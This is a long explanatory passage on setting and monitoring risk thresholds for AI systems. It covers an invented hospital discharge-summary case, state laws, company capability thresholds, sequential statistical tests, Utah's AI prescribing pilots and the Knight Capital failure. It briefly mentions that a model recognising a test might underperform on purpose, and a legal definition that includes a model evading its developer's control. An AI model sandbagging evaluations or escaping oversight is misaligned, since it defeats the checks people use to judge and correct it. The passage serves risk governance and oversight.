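Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation limit, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing may not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks between the two must be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For existing dams, engineers in Australia and the United States use a limit that becomes stricter as the potential death toll rises. A failure that would kill 10 or more people may have a yearly probability of up to about 1 in 10,000, and one that would kill 100 or more, up to 1 in 100,000.

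The aviation figure shows why such limits came late. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with a tenth of these caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of one per ten million flight-hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target by 100 to get the limit for each. They could not have set the overall target without years of flight records, and the 100 was a convenient guess.

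Reactors had too few accidents for this method, so engineers had to learn to calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The first full American study appeared in 1975, nearly 20 years after commercial nuclear power began. Dam owners adopted numerical limits on risk to life mainly from the 1990s. Until they had numbers, engineers relied on design rules, such as that no single failure should bring down an aircraft. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators copied their limits from other industries, so agreement between industries is weaker evidence than it looks.

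Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, think AI regulators can learn from nuclear energy and aviation rather than start from scratch. An article on the AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, is more cautious about the comparison and reports that participants saw difficulties in setting similar limits for AI. Both are partly right. AI regulators can copy the practice of stating a limit and making operators show that they meet it, but not the one-in-a-billion figure, because nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk anywhere near that precisely.

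### The figures in American law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

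New York's RAISE Act now has the same figures. The New York State Senate (2026) text replaces the version passed in 2025 with one close to California's. Governor Hochul signed the change on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models.

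These figures are only half of a risk threshold, because neither state limits how probable such an incident can be. Both require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their own capability thresholds. A developer that tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and one that tolerates 1 in a million could both meet this requirement.

The definition is also narrow. In the case described earlier, a bad update at 50 hospital groups caused nearly 600 serious injuries. That is far above the 50-person threshold, but the incident would fall outside both laws because an omitted dose change is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control.

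### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This is more principled than a capability threshold because it directly limits what people care about, but it is harder to check reliably than whether a model can do a particular task.

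They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Similarly, road engineers decide what chance of a bridge collapsing is acceptable, work out what load that allows, and post a weight limit. A lorry driver then only has to know what the lorry weighs. In the hospital group, three injuries a year is the risk threshold, and the 0.3% omission rate corresponds to the weight limit.

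Capability thresholds are set using risk estimates, so errors in the estimates carry over into the thresholds. This partly supports the objection that if the estimates are too poor to base a launch decision on, the thresholds will be no better. But with thresholds, the company makes the estimate once, in advance, where outsiders can criticise it, rather than in the week of a launch. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improve.

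A company that skips the first step has little basis for its limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. A moving baseline is especially risky because small increases can add up. If the hospital group allowed each new version 10% more omissions than the last, five updates could each pass and still raise the omission rate from 0.2% to 0.32%, past break-even.

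### A common minimum for AI companies

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate risk thresholds into capability thresholds for the leading companies. They wanted a shared minimum standard, measured in the same way, though any company could set stricter limits. They started from the company policies in force in April 2026, which were hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold described what a model can do, Google DeepMind's described the harm that would follow, and Anthropic had no formal threshold.

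One test of cyber capability is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as over its cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

For misuse, the paper uses a shorter form of Murray and colleagues' equation for cybercrime:

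expected harm = N × P(success) × h

N is the number of attempts a year and h is the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to each type of attack, subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor that reflects how widely the developer releases the model.

**Cyber risk.** The team starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In phishing, one of the team's ten categories, 10% of 80 million attempts a year succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. The team assumes AI adds 20% more attempts and 12% of the added attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in losses. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the ten categories together give the following totals.

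| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range if the $500 billion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

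To stay within a reference limit of $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut open-access exposure to about 1.5% of its original level. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, but the two limits are not comparable because the law's figure covers property damage from one incident, while these totals add up a year of mostly small crimes.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures are shaky. They chose the sizes of the ten categories to add up to $500 billion, and the release factors are their own guesses. They also count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. Their one firm conclusion is that the harm from open access to such a model exceeds $1 billion a year.

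Even that conclusion doesn't help set a threshold. By the team's figures, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the harm comes from simple, high-volume crime. A $1 billion limit would have ruled out open access to much weaker models too.

The proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completes the simulated attack at all within a computing budget and number of attempts set in advance. Outside testers can run this check, which makes it the most usable part of the cyber proposal. The team also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval it names, any single success meets that requirement. Ten failures in a row are not very reassuring,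 since the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

The team intends this trigger as the lowest of several and says that the live question is now where to put the higher ones.

**Biological risk.** The team found no defensible number. The equation is the same, with casualties in place of dollars, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no records exist for estimating any of its three terms, and nobody can check experts' estimates against real events.

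Measuring the model's contribution is also difficult. An attack has several stages that must all succeed. Models already help a great deal with stages that depend on information, but much less with those that depend on materials and practical skill. If one of the practical stages remains very unlikely to succeed, help with the others may hardly change the attack's overall chance of success. The team warns that the protection these practical stages provide is eroding as laboratory automation improves, and that it is weaker than it looks when an attacker has more than one way to complete a stage.

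The closest thing to a full test is Anthropic's trials of how much a model improves experts' plans. Claude Opus 4 raised the plans' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so the differences may be noise, and a model that recognises a test might also underperform. Anterola and colleagues describe a possible threshold, if the evidence existed, as a doubling of the estimated chance of success, with the improvement in the practical stages, but they decline to offer it as a working limit. Their description is more useful than a made-up number because researchers can use it to decide what to measure.

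Automated AI research could make every other risk arrive sooner. It has no single path to harm that would fit the equation, so the team bases the threshold on the rate of progress. The threshold is met when progress is at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

The figure reconciles two company policies. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's to double the normal rate over a year. Doubling the rate for a year gives 12 months of extra progress. If "several months" means three, five times the normal rate gives the same total, because each month adds four extra months of progress.

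The team measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That was 2.66 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year and did not cross the threshold.

This is the most precise of the three results, but I think it is too lax. Progress could run at four times the trend for a whole year without reaching the limit of five. Anthropic's wording would cover that case if AI had caused the acceleration. A minimum that every company has accepted will tend to be as weak as the weakest policy. The measure is also retrospective, because a model's score reflects the research that produced it, not what the model will do next. And a jump in the score may come from more computing power, although the team points out that very fast progress deserves attention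 whatever its cause.

### Investigate, pause, withdraw

With a single threshold, the hospital group could only ignore a small problem or stop 100,000 summaries. Three levels let it respond to the problem without stopping all of them.

| Level | What sets it off (any one is enough) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Over 0.25% of drafts omit the change; clinicians catch fewer than 75% of planted omissions; one serious injury follows an omission | Keep drafting, look for the cause and check more summaries |
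| Pause | Over 0.06% of signed summaries lack the change; clinicians catch fewer than 70%; the probability of a severe fault exceeds 5%; three serious injuries within eight weeks | Clinicians write the summaries until the group has found the cause and tested the repair |
| Withdraw | The group cannot find and repair the cause within three months; the same fault forces a second pause within a year; simpler software proves to do the job as well with less harm | Remove the system for good |

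Like the rest of the example, these numbers are invented, but each has a reason. The limits for pausing come from break-even and from the consequences of error. The limits for investigating leave a thin margin. If the drafts reached 0.25% and the reviewers 75%, the group would expect 3.1 injuries a year, which is already past break-even. The combined limit on signed summaries would then require a pause.

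The decision to withdraw a system depends more on whether the group can recover from a bad week than on how bad the week was. A serious fault with a known cause and a tested repair may justify only a pause. A milder fault that keeps coming back suggests that the group doesn't understand its system. The last condition for withdrawal can be met without a failure, because a system may no longer be necessary a year later.

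The group should also define what counts as crossing a threshold. Best estimates are enough for the limits on omission and catch rates, since being slightly over break-even for a week does little harm. Waiting for a best estimate would be reckless for a severe fault, so that limit is a probability of 5%.

### Who may set the limit

The arithmetic shows where AI drafts become worse than handwritten ones, but not how much harm a patient should have to accept to save clinicians time. The board should set that limit, with patients taking part, because the supplier and the project team would both gain from a high limit. Somebody outside the project should have the power to enforce it.

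The leading AI companies mostly set their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate, and 0% for explaining where its tolerance departs from other industries' norms. Knowing its models best gives a company no special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with, though it can fairly reply that it had no official limit to follow.

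Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. I find this convincing for deciding how much harm is acceptable, but less so for deciding what level of capability corresponds to that harm, because officials would depend on the companies' knowledge and could soon be out of date. It would be sensible for public authorities to set the risk limit, developers to propose capability limits that meet it, and independent testers to check both the reasoning and the models.

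American law is some way from this. Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a common minimum, so a developer that promises less is less exposed to penalties. A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would have a state office set minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It was in committee that month (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). If it passes, the office would have to decide what "unreasonable" means, and people far outside New York would bear part of any risk it accepts.

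## Detecting that a threshold has been crossed

The invented hospital group cannot check all of the roughly 1,900 summaries it produces each week, so it has to judge from a sample whether the omission rate has crossed a threshold. It may stop a sound system because one week's sample happened to include several omissions, or keep a faulty system running because the sample happened to include few. If the group requires more evidence before stopping, it will make the first mistake less often and the second more often.

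Many organisations have no rule for detecting that a threshold has been crossed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health-care tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator, had a plan for monitoring after launch. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which describes 17 radiology algorithms in use at the Mayo Clinic, reports that little practical experience has been published.

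### A weekly audit

Suppose auditors compare 200 randomly chosen drafts a week with the patients' records, and the group pauses the system if three or more drafts omit a change to the blood-thinner dose. If omissions are independent, the number in the sample follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k omissions) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of omissions. At the normal omission rate of 0.2%, m is 0.4 and the chance of three or more omissions in a week is 0.8%, so the group would have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. After the bad update, at 3%, m is 6 and the audit has a 94% chance of triggering a pause in the first week. Expected injuries fall from about 12 in the eight-week stress case to about 1.5.

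| Pause at | False alarms at 0.2% | Caught in the first week at 3% | Caught in any one week at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more omissions | 6.2% of weeks (three a year) | 98% | 12% |
| Three or more | 0.8% of weeks (one in 2.5 years) | 94% | 2.3% |
| Four or more | 0.08% of weeks (one in 25 years) | 85% | 0.3% |

Pausing at two omissions instead of three would catch slightly more bad updates but cause about eight times as many false alarms. The group can reduce both errors only by reading more drafts. If it read 400 a week and paused at four omissions, false alarms would stay at about 0.9% of weeks, and the chance of catching the bad update in its first week would rise to 99.8%.

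The last column shows that the weekly rule can be slow to raise an alarm. At the break-even rate of 0.3%, it takes 43 weeks on average, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for most of a year.

An alarm may be false. If a bad update happens once in 20 years, an alarm means, on average, about a 10% chance of a bad update, which is still above the 5% at which the group agreed to pause. If the supplier updates the model four times a year and only an update can cause the fault, the chance rises to about 60% for an alarm in the first audit after an update. It would therefore make sense to read more drafts in the days after each update and fewer in between. These percentages are averages, and an alarm set off by exactly three omissions is weaker evidence than one set off by six.

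The 94% also holds only if auditors notice every omission in the summaries they check. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that highlights sentences in the source record that a summary has probably left out. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, unaided clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions. If the hospital group's auditors found half, the chance of catching the bad update in its first week would drop to 58%, though auditors looking for a single fact should do better than that. With the software, clinicians found 60.3% themselves and coverage reached 79.0%, with no increase in review time. But on long discharge records the software highlighted about two-thirds of the sentences, so it may not save auditors much reading.

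A change in the patients can be mistaken for a change in the system. If twice as many patients in the sample had a new blood-thinner dose, a system that was still sound would produce twice as many omissions, and the false-alarm rate would rise to 4.7%. The group can avoid this by counting omissions per changed dose instead of per summary.

### Adding up the evidence

The weekly rule ignores data from earlier weeks. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative, the sequential probability ratio test, in which inspectors update a score after each item and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this test to check whether a new version of an AI agent performs worse than the previous one, with each trial costing between one cent and a dollar.

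The hospital group would compare two possibilities, an omission rate of 0.2% and one of 3%. After each draft, it adds to the score:

log(probability of this result at 3% ÷ probability of this result at 0.2%)

An omission is 15 times as likely at a 3% rate as at 0.2%, so each one adds log 15, or 2.7, to the score. A draft without an omission is slightly less likely at 3%, so it subtracts 0.028. The stopping points depend on the error rates the group accepts. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the group pauses the system when the score reaches log(0.95 ÷ 0.01) = 4.6 and declares it sound when the score falls to log(0.05 ÷ 0.99) = −3.0.

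Two omissions within about 30 drafts cross the upper boundary, as do three within about 125. If about 105 drafts in a row have no omissions, the test ends in the system's favour and a new one begins. At a true omission rate of 3%, the group would reach a decision after about 95 drafts on average, which is less than half a week's audit.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each test, not each year. At 200 drafts a week, the group would complete about 80 tests a year, so it could have an average of up to 0.8 false alarms a year. The test is also poor at detecting small changes. Telling 0.2% from 0.3% with the same error rates would take about 19,000 drafts on average, or nearly two years of audits, because each draft provides very little evidence about so small a difference.

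Hospitals have used such tests on surgeons' results, adjusting for how ill each patient was. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied one to 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts to look for hospitals where the odds of dying within 30 days were at least double those expected. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five at two hospitals. The comparison was retrospective, so it shows that the method largely agrees with a slower review but doesn't show whether using it would have prevented deaths.

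A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, works like Wald's test except that the score can never fall below zero. The group never declares the system sound and restarts the test, and a long period of good performance can't hide a later decline. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing method for clinical risk models, tests the effect of changing the alarm level, using 48 simulated runs that cover 16 diseases and contain an artificial shift.

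| Alarm level, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | False alarms | Median delay, in time windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 59 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 27 | 1 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 11 | 2 |

The highest level removed four-fifths of the false alarms and missed only three more shifts than the lowest level, which missed seven. An organisation can run the same comparison on its own data before choosing a level.

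England has monitored hospital deaths this way nationally. Between April 2007 and October 2016, Imperial College London generated 860 alerts when deaths for a particular condition or procedure passed a cumulative threshold, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*. But hospitals were sent a letter only 13 to 22 weeks after the threshold was crossed. With that delay, the hospital group's eight-week stress case would be over before the letter arrived.

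*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that monthly deaths rose in the year before an alert and fell right after. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the alert, because an alert is most likely when deaths are unusually high by chance, and deaths in the next months tend to be closer to normal.

### Tests that allow constant checking

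Computers make it easy to check a system every day, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. If the hospital group ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a fresh sample every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Anytime-valid tests solve this problem. They can be understood as a bet against the system. The group starts with an imaginary £1 and, after each draft, multiplies its stake by the ratio that Wald's test uses. If the system is sound, the bet is fair, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £100 is at most 1 in 100. The group can therefore check as often and for as long as it likes, and pause when the stake reaches £100, with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm.

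*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a formula for how long detection takes:

expected observations = log(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ average evidence per observation

At 3%, each of the hospital group's drafts provides 0.054 units of evidence on average, so detection takes log(100) ÷ 0.054, or about 86 drafts. This holds only if the fault is present when the bet begins. If a bad update followed a good year, the stake would have shrunk almost to nothing and would take more than 20 weeks to recover. The group should start a new bet at every update, or use a version that restarts automatically.

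*Who Drifted* (2026) applies the idea to pipelines in which one AI model judges another's work. A falling score may mean that the system has got worse or that the judge has changed, so the method also tests the judge on separate reference cases. The usual industry check, a rolling comparison of recent scores with earlier ones, gave false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. A better-calibrated classical method kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but detected a subtle change in the judge's leniency only 8% and 40% of the time. The anytime-valid test stayed within its false-alarm limit and detected the changes, as long as it had enough reference cases.

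Results on real data can be much worse. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) studied alarms of this kind on real streams of forecasts. Replacing the original detector didn't help, because the new one raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how a healthy stream behaves, and these streams didn't satisfy them. The system also responded to the false alarms automatically, which did damage. The paper recommends publishing how often an alarm goes off on clean data. The hospital group could measure this by replaying its rule on months when it knows the system worked well.

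### How clinical trials decide to stop

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a trial may show that a treatment helps or harms long before it is due to end. If researchers test the results five times at the 5% level, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. They therefore set stopping boundaries before the trial starts.

The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice, requires overwhelming evidence to stop a trial at an early look. With five equally spaced looks at the data, researchers may stop at the first only if the difference is so large that a useless treatment would produce one like it in no more than about one in 200,000 trials. That limit rises to about 0.1% at the second look and about 4% at the last, so a trial that runs to the end needs only slightly stronger evidence than it would with no early looks. In many trials,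 researchers require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because mistakes in the two decisions hurt different people.

The people who run a large clinical trial usually do not see its interim results. A data monitoring committee of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the outcome compares the treatment groups in confidence and recommends whether to continue. The sponsor makes the final decision, but if it overrules the committee, it must do so on the record. The hospital group could copy this by sending its audit results first to a pharmacist, a family doctor and a statistician who have no part in the project.

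Trials that stop early for benefit are disproportionately those in which chance exaggerated the effect. Suppose researchers design a trial to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, and the true effect is exactly that size. The result can cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the second of five looks only if the observed effect is more than one and a half times the true one. Stopping early also leaves fewer patients in whom a rare or delayed harm could appear.

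If a hospital ends its AI pilot after an unusually good month and rolls the system out everywhere, it will probably have overestimated the benefit. A hospital that stops early because of harm may overestimate the harm for the same reason, but it can correct that mistake by testing the system again.

### What monitoring misses

Even the best statistical rule is of little use if the data arrive too late. Injury reports often do, so the hospital group also audits omissions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses using such proxies, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome not yet known. It also distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. If the group opens a new ward, its records will look different, and a test that reacts to any difference would stop a system that works as well as before.

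A second model could check every draft, with people correcting for its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a method of this type. In the hospital group it would work roughly like this:

estimated omission rate = the checker's rate on all drafts + (the auditors' rate − the checker's rate) on the audited drafts

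Suppose the checker reports omissions in 0.5% of all drafts. In the audited drafts, it reports 0.4% and people find 0.3%, so the estimate for all drafts is lowered by 0.1 percentage points to 0.4%. This correction makes the estimate from a small audit more precise when the checker is reasonably good. But Zhang and colleagues guarantee only a limit on false alarms. A poor checker or a tiny audit could still leave a real fault undetected, which the hospital group should fear more than a false alarm.

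Under-reporting is harder to correct. One of the group's triggers is three serious injuries within eight weeks, and the bad update would cause about 12. If staff and family doctors report one injury in ten, the group would hear of 1.2 on average, and the chance of reaching three would be only 12%. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* says reports of harm are likely to be an inadequate check on AI that clears X-rays without a radiologist, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal, which can find errors that nobody has reported.

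The proxy can stop tracking the harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that writes clinical notes and an AI judge that scores them. The notes might begin to leave out follow-up instructions while the scores stay the same, and only clinicians who read the notes would notice. The paper proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge, using a CUSUM chart or Wald's sequential test. It notes that statisticians have applied sequential tests in hindsight to deaths at the Bristol children's heart unit and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

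Rising disagreement doesn't show whether the judge, the notes or the patients have changed. Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. When Bedi and colleagues compared two clinicians' labels for omissions, agreement was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for doctor–patient conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A strong language model's agreement with the clinicians was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. The hospital group has an easier task, because whether a summary includes a particular dose change is rarely a matter of opinion.

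### Evidence that expires

An update to an AI system can make months of clean audits irrelevant. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes giving health AI systems only a short licence if nobody can monitor their performance, after which they would have to pass evaluation again.

Srivastava offers a more selective rule in R-BED, his November 2026 specification. Each piece of evidence has a record of the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, data and safeguards, along with a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. The organisation also states which components the evidence depends on and how strongly. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and the strength of the dependence.

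| How the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the organisation can rely on the evidence for its existing approval until a deadline, but not for anything new. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever approved the system must reconsider the approval. An approval also expires no later than the evidence supporting it.

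A major model update would invalidate the hospital group's measured omission rate. The group might also need to repeat its test of clinicians on planted omissions, because a new layout could change which omissions they notice. The estimate that 5% of missed omissions cause a serious injury depends mostly on patients and their family doctors, so reviewing it would probably be enough.

The group needs about 12,000 drafts, or six weeks' output, to show that a new version is below the break-even rate. If the supplier updates the model every month, each version will be replaced before the group has finished testing it. The group can still rule out a disastrous omission rate of 3% quickly, since about 100 drafts without an omission are enough. A sound version would produce at least one omission in 100 drafts about 18% of the time, so the group should be ready to extend the test before rejecting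 the update.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his proposal improves decisions, and he offers the entries in the table as illustrative defaults. His rules also don't cover many small patches that add up to a large change, and he leaves it to each organisation to set a limit on the total. Tying evidence to a version is still a sound idea, and a hospital could do it with a spreadsheet, but getting the supplier to disclose what it has changed is harder.

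### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying monitoring that becomes lighter as experience grows. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The stages below combine the state's rules, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, with the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

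| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every case with a side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must also not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription.

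The agreement rule works fairly well with 100 cases. A system whose true agreement rate was 90% would pass only about 6% of the time. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A system at exactly 96% would fail about one time in five. That rate of false alarms is tolerable when failing means a longer first stage.

Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events is much weaker evidence. If none occur in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none occur in 500, as high as 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, where serious reactions are rare and the AI can choose only from a short list of established treatments, but it would be far from enough for blood thinners. Physicians' agreement with the AI is also a proxy, since those who see its choice first may accept one they wouldn't have made themselves.

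The power of an audit depends on how many cases people read, not on what share of the total they read, so a 10% sample may be less reassuring than it sounds. If the system issued 50 prescriptions a month, physicians would read only five. Setting a minimum number as well as a minimum share would prevent this.

The state has already tightened one rule about how much experience an AI needs before review is relaxed. In an earlier pilot run by the company Doctronic, AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The original agreement allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The revised agreement requires 250 for each group of medicines, so a long record with one group no longer counts as evidence about another.

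Doctors outside the companies have also pressed the state on supervision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The board now has a working group that reviews proposals before the state signs them.

The loosening can be reversed. If an acne patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians resume approving every prescription before it goes out.

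## Pausing, restricting and withdrawing a system

If a patient in Utah's acne pilot has a severe reaction, the pilot returns to full physician review, but the AI keeps prescribing. This mild response works because physicians can quickly take over the critical step of reviewing prescriptions. When nobody understands a fault, an organisation has to stop more of the system, which it may be unable to do safely without preparation.

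### Six responses

| Response | Fault it suits | In the invented hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | A small change, or one that may be chance | Auditors read 400 drafts a week instead of 200 |
| Narrower use | A fault confined to one place, task or group of people | Clinicians write the summaries at the hospital that records dose changes in ward notes |
| Rollback | A fault that began with an update, when the earlier version worked well | The group returns to last month's version |
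| Pause | A severe fault, or one with no known cause | Clinicians write every summary until the group has tested a repair |
| Withdrawal | A fault that nobody can repair or that keeps returning | The group removes the system for good |
| Recall | A dangerous fault in a product that many organisations use | The supplier disables the product at every hospital group that has it |

The table lists the mildest response first, but an organisation doesn't have to try the responses in that order. If the drafts began to omit dose changes on every ward the morning after an update, more auditing would only confirm the problem while patients went home with the wrong dose. The group should pause the system at once and then find out whether the previous version is safe to bring back.

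A system can be restricted for only part of a task. NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, covers switching off single components as well as whole systems. The hospital group could turn off only the medicines section of the draft. Clinicians would write that section themselves and still save much of the time that the full draft saves.

NIST, which is now revising the framework, lists several situations that may call for bypassing or removing a system. These include a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance and a danger that people can foresee but cannot reduce in time. Another is that the organisation cannot adequately repair the system, which could easily happen to a hospital that rents a closed model and depends on the supplier to fix it.

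Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* adapts an international guideline on recalling consumer products. It treats both recall and withdrawal as last resorts, even when temporary. That makes sense for permanently removing a useful system, but it would make a pause come too late. The hospital group agreed to pause once the probability of a severe fault reaches 5%, when the system is still probably sound.

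### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, the trading firm described earlier, had warnings, a limit and staff on duty when its software failed on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, explains why none of them stopped the failure in time.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order, but a later change disabled the counter. When customers' orders activated the code, it kept trading. The system sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes to fill 212 small ones. Knight lost over $460 million, slightly more than Srivastava and Sah's figure.

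Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If these had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

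The staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected it before they knew what was wrong.

Whether a stop has to be automatic depends mainly on how fast harm accumulates:

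harm before the stop = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to act)

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a ten-minute meeting would have cost $100 million. The hospital group's bad update injures about 1.5 patients a week, so about 0.2 patients would be injured during a day's discussion. A person can decide whether to stop it, provided someone is on duty, but an AI system that controlled drug pumps would need an automatic stop.

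Automatic stops also sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong. Knight could have afforded many false alarms, since a few minutes of missed trading would have cost far less than the failure did. It already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the software that failed. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which is about what it lost in an average 70 seconds of the failure.

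### What has to be ready

The hospital group needs to have the following in place before it launches the system.

| Needed | The hospital group's version |
|---|---|
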